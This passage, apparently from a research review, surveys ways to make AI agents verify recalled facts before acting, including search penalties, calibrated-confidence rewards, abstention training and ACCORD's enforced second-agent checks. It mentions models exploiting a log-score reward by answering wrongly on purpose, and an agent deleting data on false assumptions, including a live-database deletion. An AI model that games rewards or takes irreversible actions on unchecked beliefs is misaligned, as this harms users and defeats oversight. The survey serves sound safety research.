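|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

The model was nearly as accurate as with HiPRAG and made fewer than half as many searches, but it still searched on almost half of the questions it could have answered from memory. With a smaller model, penalizing searches from the start reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, and using a knowledge boundary measured before training reduced it to 42.8%.

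SAAS suits an agent that searches too much. It penalizes needless searches but adds no penalty for a wrong answer given without searching. Its standard for treating a fact as known is also much lower than that of Cheng and colleagues, who required ten correct answers out of ten. Two lucky attempts could therefore lead the model to stop checking a fact it often gets wrong. To train caution before a risky action, a developer would need to add a penalty for acting on a false memory without checking it.

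### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also reward a model for stating how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10%.

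A model earns the most on average by reporting its true probability of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, it earns an average of 0.49 by reporting 70%, 0.45 by reporting 50% and 0.40 by reporting 100%. Accurately reporting a probability p earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the model could sometimes do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average if the model accurately reported 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration (2026)* found that models exploit some rewards of this general kind in practice.

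Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting text was often incomplete. On similar questions, calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correct answers, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. *RL-ARC (2026)* extends this approach by also using the confidence estimates written in a model's reasoning.

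The AUROC matters more than calibration error for choosing what to check. It was 0.69 on the familiar kind of question and averaged 0.68 on the others. So even after training, given one right answer and one wrong answer, the model would be more confident in the wrong one nearly a third of the time.

### Changing the model or filtering its answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that penalising errors would make models guess less, but they didn't train a model both with and without the penalty. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with several models, including Qwen3-14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t points, and declining earned nothing. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.167 points more per question when trained with the penalty than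 when trained with errors and refusals scored equally. Both versions were tested with the penalty, which favours the one trained with it, but the result does show that the penalty changed the model's behaviour.

The main study, from October 2026, compared this training with a filter like Moon's, in which a program applies the threshold to the model's calibrated P(True) and the answering model stays unchanged. A third method, the learned selector, trains a separate copy of the model to predict whether an answer is right. These are the results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%:

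| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |

Reinforcement learning did much better than the written threshold but did not beat the simple filter. Its results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell which version of the training was best. The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Training it took about 38 minutes per run, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning, although the two methods used different amounts of data.

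The reinforcement learning may have had little effect partly because training compares each attempt with others at the same question. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 points and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The difference is 1 point in both cases, so if no attempt declines to answer, the larger penalty doesn't change what the model learns. Similarly, a reward for lookups would have no effect if the model never tried one.

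The selector didn't solve the problem for unfamiliar questions. On NQ-Open, a dataset it wasn't trained on, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored slightly worse than withholding every answer. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.787), but the probabilities fitted on TriviaQA no longer matched how often the answers were right.

### From answering to acting

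The closest evidence about actions comes from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026). Sin, Feng and colleagues trained three small models that read images and text to play games in which the answer is hidden. In one game, the agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After two lifts, the cylinder could still be under either of the two remaining cups.

An ordinary reward gives full points to a lucky guess at this stage. Sin and colleagues instead used the game's rules to compute which answers the evidence still allowed. In this example, lifting another cup scores about 0, while naming a cup scores about −7.4 even if the cylinder is there. Before each action, the agent also writes down which answers it considers possible.

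Before training, on turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own notes listed several possible answers, the models still committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the game. After training, they did so at most 2.2% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three test collections, two of which were not used in training. On RoboQuest, which involves tasks in simulated kitchens, one model's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 61.2%. Training only on correct final answers lowered average accuracy slightly.

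Rewarding the agent's notes instead of its actions didn't help. When one model's reward depended only on whether its written list matched the evidence, its accuracy on the training games stayed about the same, and its RoboQuest score fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Stating accurate beliefs is therefore not enough to make an agent act on them. Damani and colleagues reward only answers and stated confidence, so their method might also leave a gap between what a model reports and what it does.

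These agents learned to gather more evidence before answering, but they did not get better at interpreting it. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before. They also took more steps, with the model that improved most on RoboQuest going from 3.3 to 8.3 in the training games.

Researchers have not tested whether this habit would carry over to checking recollections. The agents in these games begin without knowing the answer, and the training makes them continue while they consider several answers possible. An agent with a false recollection may consider only one answer possible, so its beliefs would give it no reason to check. A wrong answer in the games also does no lasting harm. The methods in SMART, BAPO and SAAS are even less relevant to this problem, since researchers tested them on answering questions and handling requests, not on actions that are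 hard to undo.

Some evidence also suggests that a trained habit of checking would carry over poorly to other tools and tasks. The selector's probabilities failed on a second set of factual questions, and in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same model used a calculator too often but searched too rarely. A more direct experiment would alter a known share of an agent's saved notes, as the test of AMV-Guard did, and penalise the agent during training for acting on an altered note without checking it. It would then test the agent with tools and kinds of notes that were not used in training.

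### Written instructions and enforced checks

Software can require a check even if the model has no doubts. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, do this for every action that would change something, such as placing an order or deleting an email:

1. The software pauses the action and passes it to a second agent, along with the task and everything the first agent has done.
2. The second agent looks for relevant facts in that record and makes read-only requests for any that are missing.
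3. If the facts support the action, the software runs it. If not, it adds the conflicting facts to the first agent's record, and the first agent proposes another action.

The design responds to two kinds of failure. In 11 of 30 failed tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, GPT-5-mini never obtained the information it needed. In another 10, it had the information but didn't use it. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from all of a user's apps, deleted it from one and assumed no other app stored it.

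Jiang and colleagues also gave the first agent two written instructions. One told it to explore the apps before starting the task, and the other told it to read content instead of guessing what it contained. They tested these separately with GPT-5-mini:

| Setup | Standard tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions or check | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Explore first | 61.9% | not tested |
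| Read instead of guessing | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the enforced check | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The instructions account for most of the improvement, 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained on harder tasks and 8.3 of the 14.3 on standard ones, although the paper presents the enforced check as the central part of the method. The check was not tested alone, so its full effect is unclear. Completing tasks is also an indirect measure of safety, because an agent can fail a task without harming anything.

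The instructions worked much better here than in *The Reasoning Trap*, where telling a model not to use tools it didn't have only reduced its rate of inventing tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. That model was smaller, and its training had made it very likely to invent tools. The instruction in ACCORD also gave the agent something it could do, which was to read the content in front of it. Telling an agent to explore everything at the start was less useful, perhaps because it didn't yet know which facts its later actions would depend on.

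Asking the agent to criticise its own proposed changes lowered completion to 60.1% on standard tasks and 40.1% on harder ones. The agent sometimes rejected a sound action because of another false assumption, a risk with any check that relies on the same memory.

ACCORD would have paused the PocketOS deletion. A read-only request might then have shown that the live database was on the volume. But ACCORD limits the number of rejections, after which it runs the agent's next proposal even if the second agent objects. This prevents endless loops, but it is a poor rule for deleting a database. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use (2026)*, a model instead estimates the probability that a step should not run now. If that probability reaches a threshold chosen on test examples, the software blocks the step and can pass it to a person.

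An enforced check can also rely on bad evidence. *When Looking Is Not Enough*, a commentary on ACCORD, describes a benchmark called EnvTrustBench, which gives agents outdated or misleading information. The agents followed that information in 83.3% of runs, even though they could have discovered the problem. The cases were designed to mislead agents, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents make this mistake in ordinary use.

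### Where each approach works best

Written instructions are the easiest option, and they work with closed models that outsiders can't retrain. They are most promising when the agent can easily read the relevant fact and the instruction tells it where to look. But small changes in wording can have large effects, as they did in Moon's tests.

Training makes most sense when software can't easily recognise the risky step. A program can intercept a deletion because it is a distinct command, but a false sentence in a report looks like any other sentence. A model that has learned when to search can check such a claim without a second agent reviewing every line. The developer needs access to the weights and many tasks with known answers, and has to retest the trained behaviour when the tasks change. If there are enough graded examples but little computing power, a separate selector may be a better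 choice. Probe and Prefill also avoids retraining the model, but it requires access to the activations.

Enforced checks are best for actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo. They work even when the agent treats a false memory as certain, but they take extra time and model calls. In ACCORD, the share of requests that only read information rose from 70.4% to 82.7% on standard tasks. The extra checking is worthwhile before deleting a database but would be wasteful before changing the colour of a calendar entry.

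A developer can combine these approaches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deletions depend on false beliefs. A trained agent that catches 90% of them would let 2 through, and so would an enforced check by a second agent that catches 90%. Together, they would let through 0.2 on average if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes would not be independent if both agents relied on the same model's memory, so the second agent should consult the hosting company's records.
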